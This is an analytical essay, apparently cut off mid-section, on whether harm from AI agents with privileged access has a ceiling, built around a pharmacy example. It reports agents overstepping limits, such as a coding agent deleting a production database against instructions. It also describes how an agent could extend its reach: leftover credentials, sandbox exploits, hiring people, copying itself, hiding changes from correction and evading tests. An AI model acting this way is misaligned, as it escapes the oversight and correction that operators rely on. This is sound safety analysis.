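# Is there a limit to the harm a capable AI agent with access to sensitive systems can do?

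## What "bounded" and "unbounded" mean for an agent with privileged access

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as a search engine or a text editor to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent has privileged access when it has permission to read, change or control systems whose misuse would do serious harm, such as a company's customer database or the controls of a pumping station. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that cyber security agencies of five countries wrote together. People disagree about how much harm an agent with privileged access could do if it misbehaved. Some treat it as faulty software, which can damage only what somebody connected it to.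 Others think that an agent able to plan, gain further access and resist correction has no such limit.

Suppose a mail-order pharmacy has an agent merge duplicate customer records and gives it a credential (a password or digital key) for the customer database. What is the worst that can happen?

If the agent wrecks the database and the pharmacy restores last night's copy, a day's orders are lost. Whether the harm stops there depends on facts about the pharmacy that nobody has checked yet, and even an agent that is neither clever nor hostile could do more damage. The same credential may also open the backups, as it did at the software firm PocketOS, whose founder's account appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. One table in the database may contain a password for the courier company's system. Or the pharmacists may fill prescriptions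 from the dosage field, in which case an agent that merges two patients with the same name could give one of them the other's dose.

### Granted access and reach

Granted access is what the agent's credentials and connections permit, whatever its operators intended. The pharmacy meant to let the agent merge records, but it gave the agent the power to read, change and delete them. Adding "do not delete anything" to the agent's instructions does not change that access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about a real database incident in which one identity could reach both the primary data and the recovery data.

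Reach is a wider notion that covers everything the agent can affect, through its granted access and whatever it gains by further steps. Many writers call this the "blast radius", though they do not all measure the same thing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts everything one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorise something new, including network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives each agent a direct radius and an effective radius. In its worked example, one agent's effective radius (about 0.219) is four times its direct radius (about 0.055), even though every channel of influence is authorised.

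The classic way to keep reach small is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. At the pharmacy, the agent's credential would let it merge contact details but not delete customer records, open the backups or change a dose.

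Privilege escalation means gaining access that nobody granted. If the agent comes across the courier's password and uses it, it has escalated its privileges, even without bypassing any security control. An attacker can also escalate privileges through an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the identity of a trusted agent.

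So a list of permissions does not tell the pharmacy what its agent can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at file X. Answering this means checking whether he has access to the file, then whether he may change the list of people who have access, then whether he may change who may change the list, and so on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman later formalized this question. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) recounts that some natural versions of it are NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case) and others are undecidable (no procedure can answer every case correctly). But Lipton and Snyder showed that in a more restricted permission system, the time to find the answer grows only in proportion to the size of the system, as *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control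 Evaluation Framework* (2013) notes. A pharmacy with simple enough rules can therefore compute what its permissions allow, but it still has to know about the password in the table, which no permission model records.

### Three senses of a ceiling

A ceiling is a level of harm that a failure cannot exceed. People who say that an agent's harm "has a limit" may mean any of three different things.

"Bounded" may mean that harm has an absolute ceiling. Every kind of failure has one, because there are finitely many people and assets. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) give examples in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*: a war cannot kill more than the world's population, and environmental harm is limited by the size of the planet. But these ceilings are so high that they are almost no help to someone deciding whether to approve the pharmacy's agent.

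A ceiling set by access is much more informative. It holds that harm cannot exceed what the agent can touch. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives an exact version for a chain in which one agent delegates work to another. Each resource *r* carries a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse would add, and each agent has a scope and a damage budget. The most that a given agent can affect is then the set

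$$M = \{\, r \in S : d(r) \le B - U \,\}$$

where *S* is the set of resources inside its scope, *d*(*r*) is the score of resource *r*, *B* is its budget and *U* is the part already spent. The agent can affect only those resources in its scope whose score still fits within what remains of the budget. Scope and remaining budget can only shrink as work passes down the chain, so a sub-agent can never affect more than the agent above it, and an attacker who takes over a sub-agent gets no more than that position allows.

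The proof is sound, but it covers only the scores. If whoever scored the pharmacy's customer table thought of it as a mailing list and gave it 0.1, the theorem still holds even if patients get the wrong dose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes a second condition explicit. Its design treats the model as a potential adversary and aims to ensure that no agent holds authority above its ceiling, but it doesn't cover any credential or channel missing from the declared deployment, such as the courier's password. A ceiling set by access therefore holds only if the inventory of what the agent can reach is complete and somebody has correctly judged what each item on it could do.

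In the third, statistical sense, harm is bounded if the average loss is finite and people can estimate it, so that an insurer could put a price on it. This limits the average, not any single failure, and the average is hard to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the total. Suppose every failure costs at least $1,000, failures a hundred times as costly are ten times as rare, and the absolute ceiling is $100 trillion. Half of all failures then cost less than about $4,000, but a very few enormous ones raise the true average to about $316 million. An investigator who collected a hundred failures would typically find an average of a few hundred thousand dollars, which is too low by a factor of roughly a thousand. If the absolute ceiling were $1 trillion instead, the true average would fall to about $32 million, but the investigator's hundred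 failures would look the same.

In that example the absolute ceiling guarantees that an average exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Taleb and Cirillo argue more generally that when the upper limit lies far beyond anything yet observed, the data can look as though the average were infinite, and the sample mean is essentially useless. They offer a way to compute the average from the shape of the tail, but it needs the upper limit as an input.

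The pharmacy's agent may well be in this position. The harm it can do has an absolute ceiling, as always, but no ceiling set by access, or at least none that anyone can state while the courier's password sits unnoticed in a table. If the losses from such agents follow anything like the invented distribution, a record of a few dozen cases will not provide a statistical ceiling either.

"Bounded" and "unbounded" describe severity, or how much harm one failure does, not how often failures happen. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) expresses the chance that an agent causes an out-of-scope effect on a given attempt as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that it makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Better training lowers *a*, and tighter permissions lower *b*. Halving either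 one halves *e*, but the formula doesn't include the size of the harm.

In these terms, the claim that access sets a ceiling on harm means that *b* is exactly zero for every action beyond some line. In Bouke's model with constant probabilities, if *b* is above zero, however small, an agent will eventually get out if it cannot finish its task within scope, never stops on its own and has no monitor to stop it. One blocked attempt does not show that *b* is zero.

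A limit on the harm one agent can do also doesn't limit the total harm from all its copies. If a thousand pharmacies run the same agent on the same model, one flaw can make many of the copies fail at once, which is called a common-mode failure, and the harms add up.

### Two uses of the software comparison

"It is only software" can reassure or alarm, depending on what the speaker takes to follow from it.

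One view is that a misbehaving agent has a software bug, so engineers can limit the harm with permissions, undo it from backups and patch the fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean towards this view when they call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. The view has considerable merit, since least privilege was already a stated design principle in 1975 and applies whatever goes on inside the program. However, the same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests the agencies are not confident that the damage can be limited.

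On the alarming reading, software is as dangerous as whatever it controls. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares an AI system that transcribes archival documents for a military with one that works inside a targeting system. The second is not necessarily more likely to malfunction, but a malfunction there would be far worse. The study adds that what it calls pure malfunctions, which involve no misaligned goals, might still occur even if researchers learned how to give AI systems the right goals. The fact that a failure is only a bug sets no upper limit on the harm if, for example, the bug is in a field that specifies a dosage.

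On both readings, the harm depends on what the agent connects to. The reassuring one assumes that those connections are few, known and reversible, while the alarming one assumes that some of them are vital. The disagreement is mostly about particular deployments, so inspecting those deployments could settle much of it.

Another disagreement is whether an agent's failure is more like a mistake or an attack, and inspecting the connections will not settle it. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish guards against mistakes from guards against attack. Careful design can make an accidental bypass as improbable as one likes, but a guard that somebody can bypass deliberately has little value against an attacker. Both uses of the software comparison treat the agent's failure as a mistake. If an agent engages in power-seeking, gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that it was not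 meant to have, its failure looks more like an attack, and guards designed for mistakes may not stop it.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people cannot stop or correct an AI system, temporarily or permanently. Writers set very different thresholds for it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets a low one, requiring only that an agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, that the action changes something observable in the outside world, and that no safeguard interrupts the change. The pharmacy's agent would meet this threshold if it deleted a single record against orders, but not if the system blocked the attempt.

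Stix and colleagues set a much higher bar. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged only 12 concrete enough to put a monetary figure on. They organise the results by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the system from taking further harmful actions and by halting the harmful process it has already started. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards, so a deletion that is over in seconds can be irreversible and still score low.

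The lowest grade is deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, based on a 2011 United States government threshold of $1 billion, adjusted for inflation, for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. One case the paper puts in this grade is a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In the paper's example, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. Of the paper's 12 scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict. None falls below the $1.4 billion threshold, which is one reason the paper does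 not count deviation as loss of control.

A bounded loss of control, the middle grade, is one that people can eventually end, but its harm need not have a ceiling that anyone could state beforehand. The grade runs from $1.4 billion to roughly $550 trillion, the figure at which the authors place extinction, so its top is nearly 400,000 times its bottom. The measurements are also rougher than the two criteria suggest, because the authors had too little detail to estimate persistence separately and used the same dollar estimate for both. Money is an awkward proxy at the lower edge, since dosing errors that killed several dozen patients could well cost less than $1.4 billion and, if the pharmacy stopped them quickly, count as a deviation.

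### What would count as an answer

A claim that there is a limit is useful if it specifies the kind of limit, how high it is, and the conditions it depends on. For example, the pharmacy could lose at most one day's orders because the agent works on a copy of the contact details, the copy contains no passwords, and a pharmacist checks every change before it reaches a prescription. This remains true even if the model does the worst thing its access permits. Someone could check each part of that claim. It may also be correct that the agent is very unlikely to do anything worse, and that may be a good reason to use the agent, but a low probability of worse harm doesn't limit how bad the harm could be.

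Answering "no" requires either a believable path from the agent's granted access to some much larger harm, or a reason to think that no list of what it can reach will ever be complete. It does not require infinite harm, which the absolute ceiling rules out anyway. Saying that something terrible cannot be excluded is not enough, since that is true of almost any machine.

Whether there is a limit depends on the agent. A well-isolated agent has one, but an agent with an unnoticed route to a hospital's drug pumps does not. The more useful questions are how often real deployments meet the conditions for a limit, and whether they would still meet them as agents became better at finding what the inventory left out.

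## The argument that access sets the limit

An engineer deciding whether to approve the pharmacy's agent might say that she doesn't need to know whether its failure would look more like a mistake or an attack. If the agent's credential opens one table and nothing else, one table is the most it can ruin. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program can affect the world only through the permissions it holds.
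2. People can list those permissions and everything they reach.
3. Therefore, the harm a program does is at most the value of what is on the list.

The argument appeals largely because it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence or goals, which are hard to inspect. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies it by nesting an agent inside several layers of containment. The innermost layer is a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a program), and the layers outside it are restrictions on files and network traffic and a cap on spending. The paper's example is Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run in a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox, in the paper's words, "guarantees bounded damage". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends least privilege for agents, with explicit authorisation for any wider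 access.

The design-patterns paper claims only that nesting limits the damage from any single action. Suppose the pharmacy lets its agent refund up to $50 per order. The agent could still refund $50 on each of 40,000 orders, for a total of $2 million. Only the spending cap or the number of orders can limit that total.

### Who holds the view, and about which systems

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, say that with current AI technologies, the harm an AI does is limited to the power that people put directly in its control. Their claim covers the systems of 2021 and excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought was still well out of reach. For each thing an AI component controls, they ask how much damage malicious use of it could do, and treat the answer as a cap. Since the true worst case would be either unimaginably unlikely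 or the work of a superhuman AI, they approximate it by imagining that a human adversary has seized the component. Their cap is therefore an estimate of what a capable person could do with the same access.

Joseph Carlsmith also supports this argument, although he worries mostly about agents that do seek power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated a roughly 5% chance that such agents would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. But he grants that the harm from AI systems that don't seek power is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and that these systems won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. His claim is weaker than the engineer's, because "more easily" only compares these systems with agents that actively resist containment and doesn't imply that anyone has worked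 out the limit.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the broadest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the feared loss of control as two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they try to give powerful systems good values. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on a model's values. They are more optimistic about keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, using least privilege, audits, monitoring and circuit breakers that stop operations when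 a safety threshold is crossed.

They also expect organisations to hand over access slowly, because a system has to perform reliably in less critical decisions before it is trusted with consequential ones. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would not get past that first stage. In earlier work they examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

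Agents may not be following this pattern. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. The spread of agents into critical infrastructure and defence is another reason for doubt, although Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. People may still be able to block the step from capability to power, but this evidence counts against assuming that they will do so by default.

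### The ceiling as a sum

If the list of reachable assets is complete, the maximum loss is

$$L_{\max} = \sum_{i \in R} v_i\,(1 - \rho_i)$$

where *R* is the set of assets within the agent's reach, $v_i$ is the full cost of losing asset *i*, and $\rho_i$ is the share of that cost which people can recover afterwards.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent can reach two assets: a staging system (a copy used for testing) worth $20,000, with no backup, and a production database worth $2 million. If a separate backup, which the agent cannot touch, restores 95% of the database's value, the maximum loss is

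$$20{,}000 + 2{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95) = \$120{,}000.$$

Now suppose the backup sits on the same storage volume as the database. An agent that can delete the volume destroys both, so the recoverable share falls to zero and the maximum loss rises to $2.02 million, almost seventeen times as much, with the same agent, model and data. The recoverable share therefore depends partly on whether the agent can also reach the means of recovery.

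The recoverable share also depends on the kind of harm. A backup can restore deleted records but can't make leaked records secret again. If the agent can copy records out, and disclosure would cost the pharmacy and its customers $600,000, the maximum loss with the separate backup is $720,000 rather than $120,000. Adding up the losses asset by asset can also understate the total. If the pharmacy had planned to run on the staging system while it repaired the database, losing both at once costs more than the two separate losses combined. Strictly speaking, the engineer needs the cost of losing everything in *R* together.

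### Why a bug and a hostile agent have the same worst case

Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between guards against mistakes and guards against attack seemed to be a problem for any comparison between agents and ordinary software. Proponents of the access argument can answer with work from distributed computing, the study of systems of many cooperating computers.

A faulty component is easiest to deal with if it simply stops, and harder if it keeps running and gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models the harder case as treachery. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the group, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

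One traitor among three generals is enough to make this impossible if the messages are unsigned. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The loyal lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. In general, the problem can be solved with unsigned messages only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

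The traitor stands for what engineers now call an arbitrary fault, in which a component may do anything. The fault doesn't have to be deliberate, and a failing memory chip can cause one. A designer who has protected a system against arbitrary faults doesn't need to know why the component failed.

The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy's agent. Let *A* be the set of all sequences of actions that the access controls would let through, and let *L*(*s*) be the loss from a sequence *s*. The worst case is then

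$$\max_{s \in A} L(s)$$

and nothing in this expression refers to how the agent arrives at *s*. A program with a corrupted index, a confused language model and a hostile agent can all produce only sequences in *A*, so they share the same maximum. If that maximum is $120,000, it is $120,000 for all three.

However, an agent that is trying to do damage is more likely to reach the limit than a program that chooses actions at random. Suppose that the worst sequence is to delete the backup and then the database, and that there are 1,000 actions to choose from at each step. The random program would choose that pair about once in a million attempts, but the agent might choose it on its first attempt. A long run without a disaster is therefore poor evidence about the maximum harm, even if it is good evidence about how often a bug causes a disaster.

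The equivalence also holds only if the agent's permissions are enforced. Similarly, the generals' problem cannot be solved if there are too many traitors, and the version with signed messages assumes that no traitor can forge a loyal general's signature. The pharmacy's engineer assumes that the system that checks the agent's permissions works, even if the agent is faulty. If some permitted sequence of actions exploits a flaw in the sandbox, she has made *A* too small, and her maximum is wrong for both bugs and hostile agents, although a bug would seldom find that sequence.

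### From the worst case to expected harm

The pharmacy will also want to know how much harm to expect, because a severe worst case may be tolerable if it is rare enough. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt it would then lose, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, the two Federal Reserve researchers, who give only their own views in what they call a preliminary paper, write

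$$\text{expected harm} \approx P \times S \times B$$

where *P* is the probability of a harmful action, *S* is the severity if one occurs, and *B* is the blast radius, by which they mean the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope.

The probability grows with the number of actions the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each of *T* actions has the same small chance *h* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action is

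$$P = 1 - (1 - h)^T.$$

With *h* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. An agent that goes wrong once in a thousand actions is thus more likely than not to go wrong in a job of a thousand actions. With 2,000 actions, the figure is 86%. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional to *T* when *h* is small. By their own formula it is slower, since doubling *T* can never more than double *P*.)

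For severity, they multiply the size of the harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the problem in time multiplied by the chance of then being able to fix it. Unlike the recoverable share in the maximum-loss formula, ψ is a probability, so it lowers the expected loss but not the maximum. Suppose the pharmacy's staff would notice a deletion in time nine times out of ten, and could then restore everything. The expected loss from deleting the $2 million database is $200,000, but the maximum is still $2 million, because one time in ten nobody would notice in time.

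Nagaraj and Lee argue that the blast radius should be measured by what the agent could reach under stress. An attacker may exploit dormant permissions, tools the agent has never used and routes to higher privileges. Banks face a similar problem with unused credit lines, which they account for by estimating what a customer would owe at default. The pharmacy should therefore base its list on what the agent's credentials permit, not on a log of what the agent has done.

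An attack can worsen all three factors at once by making harmful actions more likely, interfering with detection, and widening the agent's access. Suppose that 97 sessions in 100 involve no attack and have a 1% chance of a harmful action, with 5% of the damage beyond repair and an exposure of $20,000. In the other three, an attacker raises these figures to 50%, 80% and $2 million. The true expected harm is about $24,000 per session, but averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages gives $142. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which also uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occur in only 3% of the simulated sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

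None of this changes the maximum, as long as the pharmacy included the dormant permissions when calculating it. Nagaraj and Lee's analysis supports part of the engineer's position. They prove that when harm is irreversible and no review can intercept it, no amount of spending on detection or reversal will keep the worst outcomes within a set limit, so the action has to be made impossible. Their analysis also gives a reason to doubt her dollar total. They argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of regulations, and that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant.

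### What has to be true for the ceiling to hold

The argument is valid, so if the limit does not hold in some deployment, one of the premises must be false there. Four conditions need checking in practice: the list of permissions is complete, something outside the agent enforces it, the agent cannot gain further permissions, and the agent has no effects through people or other systems that the list leaves out.

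Even for experts, it is difficult to identify all the harm that a single component could cause. Williams and Yampolskiy imagine several people assessing an AI that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One says the worst outcome is a lost day of production, because the backup cooling would take over. Another points out that the backup could also fail, which would destroy the core, but trusts the containment building. A third notices that containment could fail too, and a meltdown could then harm millions of people. They all agree about what the AI controls and disagree only about which other safeguards to count on. In a case study, Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at $200. In a footnote added later, they report that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, and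 that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

A conventional program does a limited set of things, so its developer can list the access it needs. That list is harder to write for an agent. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once, and there may be no developer to write the policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* adds that reviewing permissions one at a time misses the power to approve. For example, an agent with no access to patient records may still have the authority to grant it to someone else.

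The condition about enforcement rules out relying on the agent's instructions or its good judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making access read-only by default and requiring the agent to get separate permission for each write, covering one named capability, one target and a limited time. This check works the same way whether or not the agent's reasoning is sound. Having a second copy of the same model approve the requests is a much weaker safeguard, because whatever misled the first copy may also mislead the second.

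*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a year of deployments inside one organisation, where overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions from partial information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. Giving agents broad permission to read and narrow permission to write seems a sensible compromise, but an agent that can read widely can still leak a lot of information, and is more likely to come across a password that somebody left in a table.

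The access argument also depends on the agent being unable to escalate its access. Williams and Yampolskiy accept the argument for the systems of their day, but they supply some of the evidence against taking this condition for granted. They describe a 2018 case in which an AI playing a video game found a series of seemingly random moves that exploited a bug and changed its score directly. The system needed no concept of escape, because it was searching for a higher score and the bug was one way to get it. They infer that any program meant to restrict an AI's outputs may contain similar flaws, and they note that virtual machines, often used as an extra layer of containment, are vulnerable to many kinds of exploits.

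Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether an agent run by some inconspicuous company could "escape" and copy itself. They classify this as a risk of misalignment, meaning that the system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their main defence is to harden the systems that an escaped agent would attack. This may be good policy, but it makes the limit on harm depend on the security of every other company whose systems the agent might break into. The engineer cannot inspect that security the way she can inspect the pharmacy's permissions.

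Effects through people are arguably the hardest to include in the sum. Suppose the agent can email the finance director. Under the arbitrary-fault model, it might send any message at all, so if the director might comply with any message, the list must include everything the director can do. Few people would accept such a large list, because they assume that the director would refuse a ruinous request. That is a claim about human behaviour, not permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a claim when they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Tests of AI persuasion can check this prediction only if the people being persuaded have something substantial to lose.

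The same difficulty arises between agents. If one agent writes to a file that another reads, it may influence what the second agent does with its own, quite different permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats every direct link between two agents as running both ways, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through the results it returns. The paper notes that such a path shows exposure but does not prove that one agent can command another. Exposure is still the right thing to count when estimating the maximum harm.

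### When the ceiling is real but too high

Narayanan and Kapoor concede an exception even when all these conditions hold. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device, they write, could cause catastrophically widespread data loss if it misbehaved. It would not need to escalate its privileges or manipulate anyone, because it would already have access. If it could reach a billion devices, each holding $100 worth of data with no other copy, the maximum loss would be $100 billion.

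They respond that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the chance of an AI accident, and they recommend resilience and decentralisation. Dividing the billion devices among ten companies' agents would limit the harm any one agent could do to $10 billion. But if all ten ran on the same model, the same fault could affect them all and still put the whole $100 billion at risk.

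## The argument that capability and autonomy remove the limit

The engineer's list of what the pharmacy's agent can access may become wrong within a week because the agent has changed its own access. The case against a limit rests mainly on this possibility. Its proponents accept that permissions restrain ordinary programs, but argue that a sufficiently good planner treats a missing permission as another obstacle to its objective and may find a way around it.

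### Passive and active damage

Carlsmith starts by distinguishing the passive harm of a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, which may be enormous, from the harm a power-seeking agent could do. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or adapt when the clean-up crew arrives. A power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination because they copy themselves very effectively, but they can't plan.

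Carlsmith's argument covers only agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model must be good enough to predict what would happen if the agent had more computing power, or if people tried to turn it off. Money, computing time and access help with almost any objective, so an agent planning how to reach its objective will tend to find them useful, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

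In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes the same process in terms of subgoals, which a system sets for itself to reach a goal people gave it. Suppose the pharmacy tells its agent to remove every duplicate record, and a lock on old prescriptions stops it after it has removed 98% of them. Disabling the lock is then a subgoal, and the agent can pursue it without being hostile to anyone.

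Testing is also less reliable against active damage, because an agent with a bad objective has a reason to behave well during a test if passing gets it deployed. Carlsmith gives an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so that some of them slipped through. They evolved ways around both versions of the test without any reasoning, and an agent that can reason about how people test it would presumably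 find this easier.

Engineers made planes safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive each mistake to learn from it. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking agent to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose. He says a building that stores a virus capable of killing almost everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, though nobody expects that of a bridge. The comparison is fair if an agent's failure would spread the way a virus does, which depends on the agent's means of spreading.

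### How an agent could extend its reach

The access argument depends on four conditions: the list of permissions is complete, the permissions are enforced from outside the agent, the agent has no way to gain more, and it has no unlisted effects through people or other systems. An agent could defeat each condition in a different way.

The easiest way is to use a credential that somebody left unsecured, such as the courier's password, so that the condition that the list is complete no longer holds. This takes little skill, although a more capable agent is better at working out what an unlabelled string of characters gives access to.

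Exploiting a flaw in the enforcing software is harder, and it defeats the condition about enforcement. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob without giving him access to the company's bank account. This works partly because Bob isn't much of a hacker. If he were better, he might get into the account without his employer knowing, even though the rules hadn't changed. Developers have strong incentives to keep making their systems more capable, so a sandbox that holds this year's agent may not hold next year's. Defences can also improve, and if they improve faster than the agent does, the sandbox becomes more secure.

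An agent can also act through people, so the list doesn't meet the condition of covering all its indirect effects. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to obtain human labour. Payment may be the most underrated, because the agent doesn't need to be unusually persuasive to use it. If the pharmacy's agent can spend $5,000, it can hire a freelancer to do something it has no permission to do, and the freelancer may never learn who the client was. Bengio argues that an AI system without a robot body could still do great harm by manipulating people.

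If the agent copies itself to another computer, it gains access that nobody granted. While it runs only on the pharmacy's machine, the pharmacy can revoke its credential or switch the machine off, but neither would stop a copy on a server rented from someone else. Carlsmith writes that it is easy for a lab to shut down a system it notices trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder to eradicate one that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world. However, a large model needs a lot of computing power, which may be in high demand, and the agent has to buy, rent or steal it. Shlegeris argues in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* that the decisive step in a catastrophe may be a relatively easy one that takes control away from people, such as an AI gaining control of its own datacenter.

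An agent that hides from correction or outlasts it leaves all four conditions intact, but it can reduce the recoverable share in the engineer's calculation. Suppose the agent has permission to edit prescriptions and alters a few dosage fields every night. The pharmacy keeps its backups for 30 days. If nobody notices for two months, every remaining backup contains altered doses, and the 95% that the engineer expected to recover may be much closer to zero for those records. The agent has gained no access, but the loss is greater than she calculated because she assumed somebody would notice in time.

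Agents may escape notice without hiding anything, because there are too many of them. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants to outlaw large swarms. That number is his judgement, not a measurement. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything agents do, according to *Agents of Change, Indeed*.

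Many copies of an agent can also fail together, which raises the total harm but not the limit on the harm any one copy can do. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, written by a hydrologist who had never traded before, says that virtually all such trading systems rely on the same few models. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports Breeden's concern that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison. CNA also reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April that the financial system had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, although the committee thought the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

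Agents can fail together even if they aren't copies of each other and none of them malfunctions. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and its customers' agents respond by requesting servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Firms with their own servers switch them on, electricity demand spikes, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, which leaves ambulances stuck in traffic. Hundreds of people die, although each agent did what it was meant to do.

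No agent in this story escalates its privileges or resists correction, so the story doesn't depend on Carlsmith's argument. It defeats only the condition about effects through other systems. It is also a chain of guesses, so a reader who doubts one can doubt everything after it. *Agents of Chaos*, a report by Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University and collaborators, provides some evidence that small errors do grow in this way. According to SoylentNews's summary, the researchers spent two weeks attacking a system of interacting agents and saw minor errors escalate into what they call catastrophic system failures, including the destruction of servers. These were test servers, though, and losing them does far less harm than a blackout.

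### How capability changes the odds

Suppose there is a path of five steps from the pharmacy's database to a $10 million loss. The agent has to find the courier's password, work out what it opens, log in without setting off an alarm, get from there to the accounts of the courier's other customers, and redirect their parcels. If the agent has a 50% chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the path is

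$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

For a more capable agent with a 90% chance at each step, it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

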